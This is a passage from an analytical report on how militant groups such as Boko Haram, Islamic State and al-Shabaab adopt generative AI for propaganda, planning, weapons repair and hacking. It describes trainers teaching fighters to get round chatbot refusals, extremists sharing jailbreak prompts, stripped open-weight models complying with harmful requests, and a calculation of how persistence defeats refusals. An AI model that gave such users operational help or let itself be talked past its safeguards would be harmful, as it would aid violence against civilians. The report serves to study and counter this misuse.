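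Groups can also work around both drawbacks. Baele and Brace expect organizations such as Islamic State to keep people in charge of doctrine and poetry and to use AI for secondary output, such as magazines and supporters' social media accounts. They think a group that is losing ground will take more risks. The drawbacks hardly apply to pictures that nobody takes for real, like the heroic images of Irish rioters that far-right accounts shared around the 2023 Dublin riots. Baele and Brace name lower quality as a third drawback, but they expected better models to remove it.

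Using AI threatens militants' legitimacy and authenticity only when there is an audience. A commander who privately asks a chatbot about a route or a supply problem risks neither. These risks may help explain why AI propaganda has spread unevenly, but they are no reason to expect militants to avoid AI in planning, where outsiders are least able to see it.

### The comparison with organized crime

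To find out what has held terrorists back, Wells compares them with organized criminals, who also break the law in secret. Criminals seem to have adopted generative AI much faster and with clearer effects. They use deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) to defraud individuals and companies. They also produce sexual abuse images of children, make fake identity documents, and sell one another chatbots without safeguards. AI has also let people with less technical skill commit some kinds of computer crime.

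Wells doubts three common explanations for why terrorists held back from AI while criminals did not, because an obstacle that both face equally cannot explain the difference. Lack of skill or money is unconvincing because many of the tools are free and easy to use. Successful countermeasures are also an unconvincing explanation, since moderators would have to be blocking large amounts of AI-made terrorist material while still struggling to stop the ordinary kind. Ageing or hierarchical leadership may slow a group such as al-Qaeda, which has tended to put long-term survival ahead of innovation, but long-established and hierarchical crime groups have adopted AI successfully.

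Two explanations are more convincing. Some militants have ideological scruples about their tools, while criminals have few. Terrorists have also gained relatively little from AI so far, so they have had less reason to keep trying it.

Wells calls the comparison inexact, and two further differences weaken it. Fraud relies largely on persuading strangers with text, voices and pictures, all of which generative AI can produce. The gap may therefore reflect differences in the tasks more than in the people. Fraud is also easier to see, because victims complain and banks count their losses, while a fighter's use of a chatbot goes unreported. Comparing militants' fraud with criminals' fraud would remove much of this problem. CSIS expects AI to help militants raise money through fraud, though generally with less skill than gangs that exist only for profit.

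### The case that institutions overstate the threat

Some sceptics go further and argue that governments and analysts habitually exaggerate what terrorists will do with new technology. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western leaders warned that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, made that link part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States. By the spring of 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. Meanwhile, attackers had turned to knives and vehicles and livestreamed killings on social media.

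Such exaggeration could come from what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. People find a danger more plausible the more often they hear about it, so they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. Officials then come under pressure to act on a fear that has grown without new evidence.

Martini (2026), in *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, examines the reasoning in two 2021 reports from United Nations counter-terrorism and crime research bodies. The UN bodies found no evidence that terrorists had used AI directly to improve an attack, but advised readers that it was "prudent to assume" terrorists knew about the technology. If a lack of evidence is treated as a reason for concern, no finding can reduce the concern. The UN bodies also asked 27 experts how likely malicious use was, and 44% chose "very likely", 56%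 "somewhat likely" and none "unlikely". The experts then scored the likelihood of fictional scenarios, and a bomb attack involving fake passports scored highest, at 3.8 out of 5. Martini argues that such scores make speculation look like measurement.

Martini's study closely reads two documents, so it shows how their writers reasoned but not how large the threat is. The experts were right that militants would use AI, though they had little evidence for it in 2021.

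Exaggerating the threat of AI-assisted terrorism diverts money and officials' time from other problems, including hostile states and criminal hackers, who may do more damage with the same tools. It can also justify intrusive surveillance. CSIS suggests that the misuse of AI in the name of counter-terrorism may be one of the greatest long-term dangers. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 handbook chapter, compares the growth of state power to a ratchet. Militants adopt a technology, the state responds with new criminal offenses and powers, militants adapt, and the state expands its powers again. Baele describes extremist use of AI as still "sporadic and disjointed", but criticizes the reassuring view as well as the alarmed one, partly because it ignores what governments and technology companies may do with their own increased power.

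Analysts have underestimated militants as well as exaggerated the threat from them, so past exaggeration does not prove that the present warning is exaggerated. Broekaert and Clarke cite drones as an example. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, a terrorism researcher, admitted that he had dismissed early warnings because he pictured militants trying to copy large American military drones, which air power could easily destroy. Islamic State bought small commercial drones instead. A very unlikely attack may also deserve attention if it could kill thousands. CSIS takes that position on biological weapons, though it rejects the idea that AI has removed the practical barriers to making them.

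### What sceptics concede, and what would prove them wrong

Sceptics accept that small gains in capability can matter. CSIS expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and says that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already dangerous or a capable group attacks often. Broekaert and Clarke think it almost certain that more attackers inspired by Islamic State will consult chatbots, and warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects. They consider open-weight models, which no company can monitor, especially worrying. They also concede that few plots are known partly because many foiled plots never become public.

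The claim that adoption is slow is the easier of the two to refute. Former Boko Haram members' accounts of routine use are already strong evidence against it for one movement, and similar accounts from unconnected groups would make it hard to defend in general. A rise in court cases involving AI would be weaker evidence. Wells expects one anyway, because ordinary people, especially the young, are replacing search engines with chatbots. If half of all young adults used chatbots for everyday questions, investigators should expect to find chatbot conversations on about half of young suspects' phones, even if AI had made no difference to any plot.

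Different evidence would count against the claim that AI adds little capability. One example would be a group that, with the same people, money and suppliers, succeeds at something it had repeatedly failed to do before it had AI. Another would be untrained attackers who botch far fewer attacks with a chatbot than similar attackers do with manuals and search engines. For propaganda, an example would be a rise in recruitment among speakers of a language that a group could reach only through AI translation, with no local recruiter or new grievance to explain it.

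## The view that adoption is fast and already raises capability

Some researchers and threat analysts think that militants already gain a good deal from AI and that outsiders missed this because they were focused on propaganda. In HSToday, Juelich argues that earlier work "significantly underestimated" how widely terrorist groups use AI and what they use it for. Rebecca Hersman, an American national security expert, sees the same pattern in her own research. In November 2025 the Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), which monitors jihadist media, announced a "new era of terrorism". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

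Juelich and Hersman write about the daily problems of armed groups, MEMRI's researchers mostly about jihadists and their sympathizers, and Anthropic's analysts about hacking. Their arguments support one another, but each could be right even if the others were wrong.

Interest, at least, came quickly. James Stevenson, a doctoral researcher writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a post from 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. In it, a frequent user of an Islamic State chat server claimed to have asked the chatbot how to "establish the Caliphate" and judged its answer "smarter than most activists". The post is evidence of curiosity but little else.

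### The operational middle ground

Public discussion of AI and terrorism tends to focus on visible propaganda and on biological or chemical weapons, which AI companies fear most. Juelich thinks governments and companies should look at what she calls the "operational middle ground" between them. Armed groups have to fix vehicles, move supplies, work out how captured equipment functions and find out why a raid failed. A chatbot can give some help with all of these, and Juelich told the Washington Examiner that militants understood it as "a general-purpose technology". Hersman calls this kind of help "operational assistance" and includes surveillance and the choice of targets. She grants that such activities may not be technologically sophisticated, but argues that AI removes obstacles that used to complicate them.

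Small improvements across many tasks can add up. Suppose an attack has six steps, each with an 80% chance of going right, and all six have to. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 26% of the time:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If AI raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 85%, the whole attack succeeds about 38% of the time, an increase of over 40%. If AI helps with just two of the six steps, the attack succeeds only about 30% of the time. Sceptics tend to assume that AI improves one or two steps, mainly the search for information, while Juelich's interviewees described using it before, during and after operations. Broekaert and Clarke accept that small efficiencies compound, but judge that AI only moderately increases the severity of likely scenarios such as operational planning. The two sides therefore disagree about how many steps AI improves and by how much.

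Gains in one area may also produce gains in another. For example, better recruitment can bring in people with technical knowledge who can improve the planning. Juelich's study, as quoted by ASIS International, states that such combinations allowed complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares several improvements with one, and leaves open whether a group could have made the same improvements without AI.

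In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ryan Brobst, a military analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the likeliest harm from AI is that ordinary attacks become more effective, since terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. He thinks easier access to information can help attackers with incompetence and poor logistics, which sceptics treat as limits that AI cannot remove. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 deaths by his count) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130), and attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics.

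These comparisons are weaker evidence than Brobst suggests. By his own account, the Oklahoma City bombers learned partly from military training, and several of the Paris attackers had fought for Islamic State in Syria and had its organizational support. The deadlier attack in each pair was also carried out by more experienced people, which is consistent with the older research on tacit knowledge.

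His hypothetical example of a captured weapon is more persuasive. Militants in Africa seize a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate, and AI translates the manual into their own language. They already have the weapon and somewhere to practise with it, so information is what they lack. If this case is typical, the same chatbot should do more for an armed group with territory than for a lone attacker who has neither equipment nor a place to train. The uplift would still depend on whether the group could have learned to use the gun another way, such as by finding a Russian speaker.

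MEMRI's 117-page report goes beyond the middle ground. It covers three years of material on Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis of Yemen and lone attackers. In the preface, quoted by Swindle in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*, retired American general Paul Funk suggests that the biggest benefit to jihadists may come from finding "as-yet-unknown vulnerabilities" in security systems and infrastructure. The report's examples include attackers who consulted chatbots or wore camera glasses with AI features, but none of the examples Swindle describes involved AI revealing a previously unknown weakness. Funk's suggestion is a forecast, and it is most plausible for software. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, recalls that Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos 5 model that spring because of its hacking abilities.

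### Coaching

An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, accepts the sceptics' point that most of what a chatbot tells an attacker was already online, but argues that people lacked a bridge between having information and "the ease of acting on it". The article draws on tests by Alice, a company that sells AI safety services and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but its argument does not depend on the tests.

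A manual helps readers understand a task, but they still have to find the right manual, adapt it to their circumstances, notice when something goes wrong and work out why. A chatbot can explain the same point another way, adjust its advice to what the user has and suggest why an attempt failed. Kenney's novice driver could describe the jack-knifed trailer and get a correction before trying again. The driver would still have to practise, though perhaps with fewer failed attempts.

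One former commander told Juelich that a chatbot was "like a human robot", the New York Times reported in July 2026. Other attackers appear to use AI in a similar way. Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber examined plots from 2025 and found people using chatbots for "step-by-step, interactive guidance", as well as to speed up research and visualize scenarios, according to Small Wars Journal. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI acted as an operational assistant. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) summarizes his findings, which link these cases to more than 70 deaths. Both sets of cases show that attackers sought coaching from AI, but not that it made them more effective, and the deaths Hadley counts could include some that would have happened without it.

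Google disputes how much its chatbot, Gemini, could have helped Boko Haram. A spokesman told the Times that the company's experts had reviewed Juelich's work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an interest in saying so, but its assessment and the commander's enthusiasm could both be honest. An answer too vague for a novice may be enough for an experienced bombmaker, who can fill in the gaps and recognize a mistake. If so, coaching would help people with some skill more than people with none, which makes it more worrying in the hands of armed groups than of lone attackers.

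### Agents that do the work

Even a well-coached user still has to carry out the operation, but Anthropic's analysts argue that in hacking this limit has largely gone. Most of the operations they describe from December 2025 to August 2026 used AI to run or coordinate the intrusion itself, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Breaking into many organizations at once used to take a team to scout for weak points, write tools and sort through the stolen data. The analysts write that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. Their examples are a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy, all of whom kept up campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. As a result, investigators can no longer infer who was behind an attack from its quality.

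The method has also spread. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-backed campaign had organized AI agents to carry out attacks, and by September 2026 its analysts were seeing the same approach among every class of actor they investigated. Free software that anyone can download now reproduces much of the method. If that software contains the skill, a hacktivist can acquire it without the kind of visit that al-Qaeda's operatives made to Hezbollah.

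Anthropic measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and its analysts use their own judgement to estimate what the same people could have done a year earlier. They chose the most notable and novel cases, which they say "aren't typical misuse". Such cases can show what AI lets a determined user do, but not how often people try and fail. Many of the operators were criminals or worked for states, so there is less evidence about hacktivists than the slogan about unsophisticated attackers suggests.

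### Safeguards against a group that keeps trying

A company can test its safeguards by sending a harmful request and recording whether the model refuses. Juelich argues that such a test resembles the behavior of one curious person more than that of an organized group. She wants safeguards tested against trained users who share methods, change accounts and "keep coming back", as her interviewees said Boko Haram's users did.

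Persistence changes the odds considerably. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, one attempt has a 10% chance of getting through. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. Ten tries by an untrained person are therefore less likely to succeed than a calculation assuming independence implies. A trained group, however, learns from each refusal and shares what worked among its members. Only one member needs to get an answer, because the others can use it too.

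Extremists outside Boko Haram cooperate like this too. Researchers from Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, found Telegram channels devoted to AI. They describe in Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* how extremists exchanged prompts, worked out together how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of subscriptions. CREST reports similar habits in far-right online communities, where users banned from platforms taught others about the limits of moderation. Leaderless networks are bad at passing on practical skills, but they can be quite good at sharing prompts because anyone can copy the text.

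However, companies can also read the open channels where extremists share methods, and fix the weaknesses discussed there. Every failed attempt also gives a company's monitors another chance to notice the account. A persistent group is therefore competing with the company to learn faster, and which side is ahead may change with each new model. Juelich's study does not test whether the methods her interviewees described would work on current safeguards. She notes, though, that the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable attack plans.

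### The weakest provider

If one company made its chatbot impossible to misuse, a militant could still try another. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich told the Washington Examiner, and her interviewees described moving between tools in search of an answer. On this argument, the risk of misuse depends on the least careful provider a militant can reach, so improvements by the most careful ones do little.

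Open-weight models strengthen the argument because nobody can enforce safeguards on them after release. According to CSIS, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models, 100,333 text-to-image models, 5,670 text-to-speech models and 1,723 text-to-video models on 26 May 2026. CSIS adds that independent developers have had little incentive to build in protections, and that the newest open models are "likely not far behind" those of the large companies. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 12 months. The War on the Rocks essay notes that these models are free and can run on relatively simple devices. When Tech Against Terrorism tested open models without their safety controls, the models complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026).

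CSIS's total makes the danger seem greater than it is, because many of the entries are small models or altered copies of other models. An attacker needs only one good model, so the quality of the best freely available model is a better guide to the danger than the number available.

The provider with the weakest safeguards may also have a less capable model. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, so strict safeguards at the leading companies delay access to the newest capabilities, a delay missing from Juelich's remark. Its value depends on the task. In hacking, where new models can do things that older ones could not, a six-month delay gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses. The weakest-provider argument is strongest for the mundane tasks of the middle ground, such as translating a manual or planning a supply route, where last year's model is probably good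 enough and the delay protects almost nobody.

Boko Haram preferred company-run chatbots even though open-weight models were available. This suggests either that the commercial products were better or easier to use, or that their safeguards did not obstruct users enough to drive them away. Militants may use open models more if companies become stricter.

### Why public evidence may understate use

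Forums and Telegram channels do not show what a commander privately asks a chatbot, and the people who know rarely talk. Juelich told France 24 that she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and that the interviews still required "a lot of trust building". Few researchers could quickly arrange similar interviews with another armed group.

The available evidence is scattered. AI companies can see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold classified reports, and researchers hear from former members, but nobody combines this information. Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where government officials with security clearance and representatives of AI companies would do this. She considers interviews like Juelich's imperfect alone but much more valuable alongside other intelligence.

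The published cases also lag behind the technology. Juelich's interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, according to the military magazine ADF, so they described models that are now several generations old. Anthropic's 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, its analysts found no misuse of the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. On this view, if militants gained from older systems, they should gain more from newer ones.

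That inference is reasonable for open-weight models but weaker for company-run ones, because safeguards may have improved along with ability. Anthropic says the protections on Fable and Mythos have greatly reduced their usefulness for harmful hacking.

Hidden use is also hard to argue from, because militants who use AI in secret leave no more trace than militants who don't use it. Martini's objection to treating missing evidence as grounds for concern applies here too. Juelich has a better answer than most, since she looked for evidence and found a great deal, but she studied one unusually adaptable movement. She infers that Islamic State has "likely" given similar training to its other branches, which is plausible but has not been shown.

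### Where the case could fail

The claim that AI has already raised capability is the weakest part of the case. HSToday notes that Juelich's study does not claim AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The fighters who reported improvements were also gaining experience, and people who admire a new tool tend to credit it with things they would have learned anyway. Their account of what they did is enough to support the case for fast adoption, but the case for uplift also depends on their being right about why things improved.

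Fieldwork elsewhere could undermine the claim about adoption. If researchers similarly interviewed former members of several other Islamic State branches and heard that commanders had tried chatbots and lost interest, Boko Haram would look like an exception. To be a fair test, the interviews would have to cover 2025 and 2026, when better models were available.

The most useful evidence on whether AI raises capability would compare units of the same movement. Boko Haram's leaders restricted AI to selected users, so some units presumably had better access to its advice than others. If units with access failed as often and lost as many fighters as those without, the improvements that former members described probably came from something else. Experiments could test the coaching argument directly. The argument would be much weaker if volunteers with a chatbot fixed unfamiliar equipment no faster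 than volunteers with a manual and a search engine.

A fall in total deaths from terrorism would be much weaker evidence against the view, because deaths also depend on army offensives, rivalries between factions and who holds which territory. A group could become more capable with AI and still kill fewer people.

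## Do armed groups pass AI skills to one another?

Former members of Boko Haram say that foreign jihadists came to their camps and taught them to use AI. This is the best-documented case of one armed group passing AI skills to another. Juelich published their accounts on 10 July 2026 in *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy whose title quotes a former commander. The study offers better evidence that training took place than that AI made the group more effective, because a fighter can say who ran a course and who attended far more reliably than whether a chatbot made a later raid succeed.

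Juelich interviewed people from Boko Haram's two main factions, which are rivals. Islamic State West Africa Province is aligned with Islamic State, and the other faction is usually called JAS. The Boko Haram conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International.

### What former members described

One former commander remembered dozens of members crowding into a room around a big screen while foreign instructors, whom the members called "the white guys", showed them how to use the leading chatbots (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). He said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo, and he could date the session only to "sometime during 2023 or 2024".

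HSToday reports that former members of the Islamic State faction described repeated in-person training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One gathered about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers, some of them linked to Islamic State, brought laptops, set up accounts, taught people how to question a chatbot and get around its refusals, and stayed in touch online afterwards. JAS members said they had also received training, but from different jihadist contacts.

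Both factions then set up AI units, which ASIS International says have between five and 20 people. Each unit questions the chatbots, turns the answers into advice for commanders, and trains others. The units also manage accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State's contacts outside Nigeria.

Most fighters are not allowed to use the AI tools. Juelich, a terrorism researcher, said in the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) that only mid-ranking commanders and those above them have access, and that the factions restrict phones and the internet in a similar way. The factions rely heavily on coercion, she said, so they don't trust their own foot soldiers. Fighters with questions send them to a commander or the AI unit and get the answers back.

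Interviewees described using AI at every stage of an operation. Beforehand, it helped them identify and repair captured weapons, work on explosives and plan the attack. Some asked it for advice on changing tactics during operations, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. One said members turned to the AI whenever something was unclear. Much of this use was mundane, including vehicle repair and logistics.

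### When it happened

Accounts of the study give conflicting dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 dates the latest to mid-2025. Juelich gives summer 2025 and early 2026. The Washington Examiner likewise gives 2025 and 2026, and Chow, writing in July 2026, says "over the past year". Juelich's dates are preferable. The conflicting dates probably refer to the period that the interviewees described, which she gave in the podcast as 2023 to early or mid-2025.

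The interviewees' departure dates are harder to establish. ADF says they were last involved in 2024. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which carries an interview Juelich gave to AFP, says the study covers 2023 and 2024 and that one militant could speak about 2025. Yet HSToday reports that the training continued into 2025, and Chow describes AI use as recent as the middle of that year. These accounts are consistent if nearly everyone had left by the end of 2024 and the study's information about 2025 came from one person, or very few. That person may still have been a member or may have heard about later events from former comrades.

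The study therefore has many witnesses for 2023 and 2024, hardly any for 2025 and none for 2026, although some of the interviews took place in 2026. It is reasonable to guess that the factions still use AI, since they had put people and money into it.

### Four steps of learning

Jackson's team at RAND divided a group's learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge, and the Boko Haram accounts touch on all four.

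The factions learned to use chatbots from the same people they used to ask for military information, and they now need those people less for routine questions. Boko Haram takes many of its weapons from soldiers and raided bases. Juelich said that when fighters captured an unfamiliar weapon, they used to ask Islamic State's network and wait for an online reply or a visiting trainer. Now a commander looks it up with a chatbot in camp.

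This supports the prediction that deeper skill with AI spreads through personal contact, especially because two rival factions each describe learning from outsiders. It gives less support to the prediction that simple uses spread without teaching. ChatGPT was free to anyone who could get online, yet the commander first saw its maker's logo when a foreign instructor showed it to him. Tight control of phones and the internet may explain this, because fighters who are rarely online cannot pick up a consumer product the way Patrick Ryan picked up his timer. Adoption was quick once the trainers arrived, and the training began in about 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

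Interpreting the answers was harder. Users compared replies from different chatbots and knew that some were wrong. "Sometimes we still have to supplement with our brain," Juelich recalled them saying. Some members died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, and she could not establish whether the advice was wrong or the members had made a mistake carrying it out. If the factions couldn't tell either, they could not correct the error. The IRA's mortar crews had the same problem until their engineers heard about the failures.

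Boko Haram also used the chatbot to help interpret a failed attack. One former fighter told Juelich that his faction had sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and that they learned from AI that it could make sense to send only 20. His account is good evidence that the faction used AI to review a failure, but poor evidence that AI made the faction more capable, because armies have long known the advantages of small, well-coordinated units and the faction might have learned the same lesson from losing 60 men.

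The Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases and towns, and members of the Islamic State faction, who had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, asked AI how to do it. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to a former commander's account reported in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. A former member quoted by eNCA said that after repeated practice "the next time we attacked, we could jump". The chatbot gave some instruction, but the riders still had to learn through practice, as one would expect from Kenney's distinction between technical knowledge and practical skill. This is the clearest support in the study for the prediction that written advice will not replace practice. The case also shows that a group may get what it wants despite heavy losses, if it has enough men and its leaders are willing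 to lose them.

Boko Haram's AI units spread their knowledge by training commanders, and the large session brought people together from across the territory. Limits on access hinder this, because a foot soldier whose weapon jams must describe the fault through intermediaries, and details get lost on the way. The limits also reduce the risk that a phone gives away a camp or that a disaffected fighter learns too much. Earlier militants faced the same choice between secrecy and learning, and Boko Haram seems to have favoured control.

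HSToday infers that a capability with its own staff, devices, payments and rules is more durable than any one member's knowledge. That is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it, because its witnesses had left and could not see whether the units outlived the people they knew. The factions also show signs of depending on outside trainers. Members told Juelich that their main limitation was a shortage of members proficient with AI, and selected users went to the trainers when a chatbot would not answer. Without those contacts, the factions would lose some of their skill, even with the same laptops.

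The remaining prediction, that militants prefer proven methods, holds up fairly well. The factions used AI for guns, bombs, drones and motorcycles, all of which they already had. But according to eNCA, the factions also learned from chatbots about some types of explosive device they had not used before. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. The Decoder quotes Juelich as treating this as a warning, while noting that the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

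### How far to trust the accounts

Juelich interviewed 27 people 57 times. Repeat interviews let a researcher check details and give nervous witnesses time to open up, but they don't show that a consistent story is true. Former members may exaggerate a skill that makes them interesting to a researcher from Cambridge, or play down their own part in something that killed people. Their memory is least reliable for dates, as in the commander's "2023 or 2024".

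Agreement between the factions is better evidence. Members of both described outside trainers, dedicated units and tight restrictions on access, and rivals have little reason to coordinate a story. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the interviewees had compared memories after leaving the factions.

According to ADF, the study's witnesses included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, the kind of people whom the factions allowed to use AI. They could explain how an AI unit worked, which a random sample of foot soldiers would have known almost nothing about. But relying on their accounts could make AI seem more central to the factions than it was. The interviews can't establish what share of attacks involved a chatbot, or how many commanders went to the training and never used it.

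Other specialists' findings are mixed. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. An article for GNET described AI use by African terrorist groups as emerging, "with little sophistication". Juelich attributes such disagreements to groups having reasons to conceal their use of AI. In the podcast, Byman added that many analysts of the subject made their names studying social media and may expect AI to resemble it. Neither point proves that groups elsewhere are hiding similar use of AI.

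The AI companies could check parts of what Juelich's witnesses said. The witnesses named the chatbots, described paid subscriptions and gave rough dates. If a company can identify the accounts, its records should show when the questions began, what the model answered and whether the questions continued after 2024. Like the study, these records would not measure uplift, but they would provide a log of events the witnesses described from memory. Companies have mostly responded that their safeguards have improved since the period she studied. Juelich accepts that some have, but argues that the latest models can still be jailbroken. Interviews about 2023 and 2024 cannot settle whether she is right.

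### Did other branches get the same training?

Islamic State has the means to train its branches. *A Globally Integrated Islamic State* (Zelin, 2024) describes an organization more closely integrated across its global network than al-Qaeda ever was. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, an office that Islamic State created to manage its distant provinces became the General Directorate of Provinces, the organization's most important institution. The directorate already handles communication between branches, so it could send trainers to several of them.

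That makes Juelich's inference that other branches have had similar training more plausible, but it is still an inference about how the skills spread, based only on what appeared at the receiving end. The JAS accounts also complicate it, because that faction is a rival of the Islamic State branch and still found someone to teach it. The skills therefore did not travel only through Islamic State's official structure. If one jihadist network can supply a trainer to JAS, cutting the link between Islamic State and its provinces would not stop the training altogether.

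Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in March that guidance from Islamic State Khorasan Province, the branch in Afghanistan, now endorses AI after earlier scepticism. Tricia Bacon, a professor at American University who studies terrorist groups, said in the podcast that this branch uses AI more often because it wants to expand and publish in new languages. That would explain why it adopted AI for propaganda, but it doesn't show that foreign trainers visited Afghanistan.

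### Why al-Shabaab has lagged

Bacon, who had recently returned from Somalia, said al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, seemed to be "a little bit behind" the Nigerian factions, though she stressed that she did not know everything the group was doing. Al-Shabaab does learn from other armed groups. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have trained some of its members to use drones, and those members are now training others.

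She gave several reasons for the lag. The United States has been striking al-Shabaab from the air at an unprecedented pace, so the group closely monitors its members' use of phones and the internet. It is already adopting drones, and any organization finds it hard to adopt two new technologies at once. Its propaganda operation also worked well in Somali, Swahili, Arabic and English before generative AI, so it had less need for AI in propaganda, the first use other groups made of it. Older methods that still work have similarly slowed the adoption of cryptocurrency.

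The Somali government has been using AI against al-Shabaab. It has put cameras across Mogadishu that track vehicles, licence plates and drivers, and Bacon said these had greatly reduced the group's use of car bombs there. The government was also preparing to monitor Somali-language social media. Bacon warned that a government can turn the same tools on its political opponents.

Al-Shabaab's case therefore suggests that personal ties are not enough to spread AI skills. Contacts teach the skills they have and the student wants, which in this case meant drones. A group must also be able to get online without inviting an air strike. Bacon is not confident the gap will last, since the same pressure could push the group towards AI as it loses people.

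The comparison is also relevant to Horowitz's claim that older groups are slower to change. Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s, so it was about 20 years old when the trainers came, yet it adopted AI quickly. Al-Shabaab is a similar age and has been slow. Ties, need and safety explain the difference better than age does. Bacon is curious how organizations founded after AI became common will compare, since they could build their routines around it from the start. If they learn faster than Boko Haram did, Horowitz's claim will have more support in the case of AI than it does now.

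### Guides, workshops and a forum post

Outside Nigeria and Somalia, most of the public evidence is material that jihadists have published or announced. An Islamic State guide to using AI appeared in 2023. In February 2024 an al-Qaeda-linked group announced an AI workshop. In April 2025 the Qimam Electronic Foundation, an Islamic State media arm that specializes in information security, published "A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers" in English and Arabic, according to ActiveFence's *AI Through the Lens of ISIS*. ActiveFence, which sells online safety services, calls the guide's classification of AI tools scant and says the guide mixes instruction with ideology. In November 2025 a user on a forum for Islamic State supporters urged others to use AI.

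These items are evidence that somebody wanted to distribute knowledge, but not that anybody learned it. A guide contains explicit knowledge, so Kenney's criticism of online bomb manuals applies to it too, since a reader can finish it without being able to do anything new. A single forum post is even weaker evidence, since anyone can urge anything. The workshop would be the most interesting of the four, because a class allows questions, but an announcement doesn't establish that it took place or that anyone attended.

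The publications do, however, make the interviewees' timing of the training more plausible. Islamic State supporters were writing instructions on AI in 2023, the year the first trainers reportedly reached Nigeria. The 2025 guide's attention to dangers is also consistent with how Boko Haram's leaders adopted AI while restricting its use.

Islamic State and al-Qaeda may want different things from AI. In Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* (How are terrorist organizations using AI?), published in October 2026, a research fellow at George Washington University concluded that Islamic State treats AI as a tool for immediate use, while al-Qaeda plans for a long war. That fits Wells's view that al-Qaeda puts survival ahead of innovation. It also fits al-Shabaab's slowness to adopt AI, although Bacon's local explanations would account for that without any difference in doctrine.

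Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the one that describes AI-run break-ins, includes a weapons-software case linked to Yemen. The case is evidence of use more than of teaching, because a company's records begin when somebody opens an account and seldom show who taught the user what to ask. The link to Yemen matters because the Houthis already have students in Somalia, to whom they could pass on any skill they gained in writing weapons software with AI. However, the skills Bacon describes them teaching are drone skills, and the link to Yemen does not establish that the Houthis were involved in this case.

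### Networks without trainers

Online supporters have no camps, instructors or AI units, yet they were the first to take up AI propaganda. Juelich said in the podcast that unofficial media outlets began using AI well before most of the groups they support, with Islamic State Khorasan Province something of an exception. Followers of extremist groups also regularly ask how AI could help them plan attacks, according to the German broadcaster DW. The prediction that simple uses spread without teaching fits these people, who are online all day, much better than it fit Boko Haram's camps.

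Networks like these can keep technical material in circulation for years, even after its author is arrested or any one channel is closed. After Islamic State lost its territory, including the camps and workshops where it had trained people in person, it moved technical instruction online, where a loose network of supporters shared guides. Another article for GNET follows one contributor who began publishing a series on drones in short instalments in April 2024, and describes how encrypted platforms help keep such material available.

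Advice on AI ages differently from a weapons manual. A description of a clockwork timer stays correct for as long as anyone makes clockwork timers, whereas a company can change its chatbot overnight, and a trick that worked on one model may fail on the next. Suppose that a fifth of a network's tips for getting round safeguards stop working each month. Of 100 tips saved in January, about seven would still work a year later:

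100 × 0.8¹² ≈ 7

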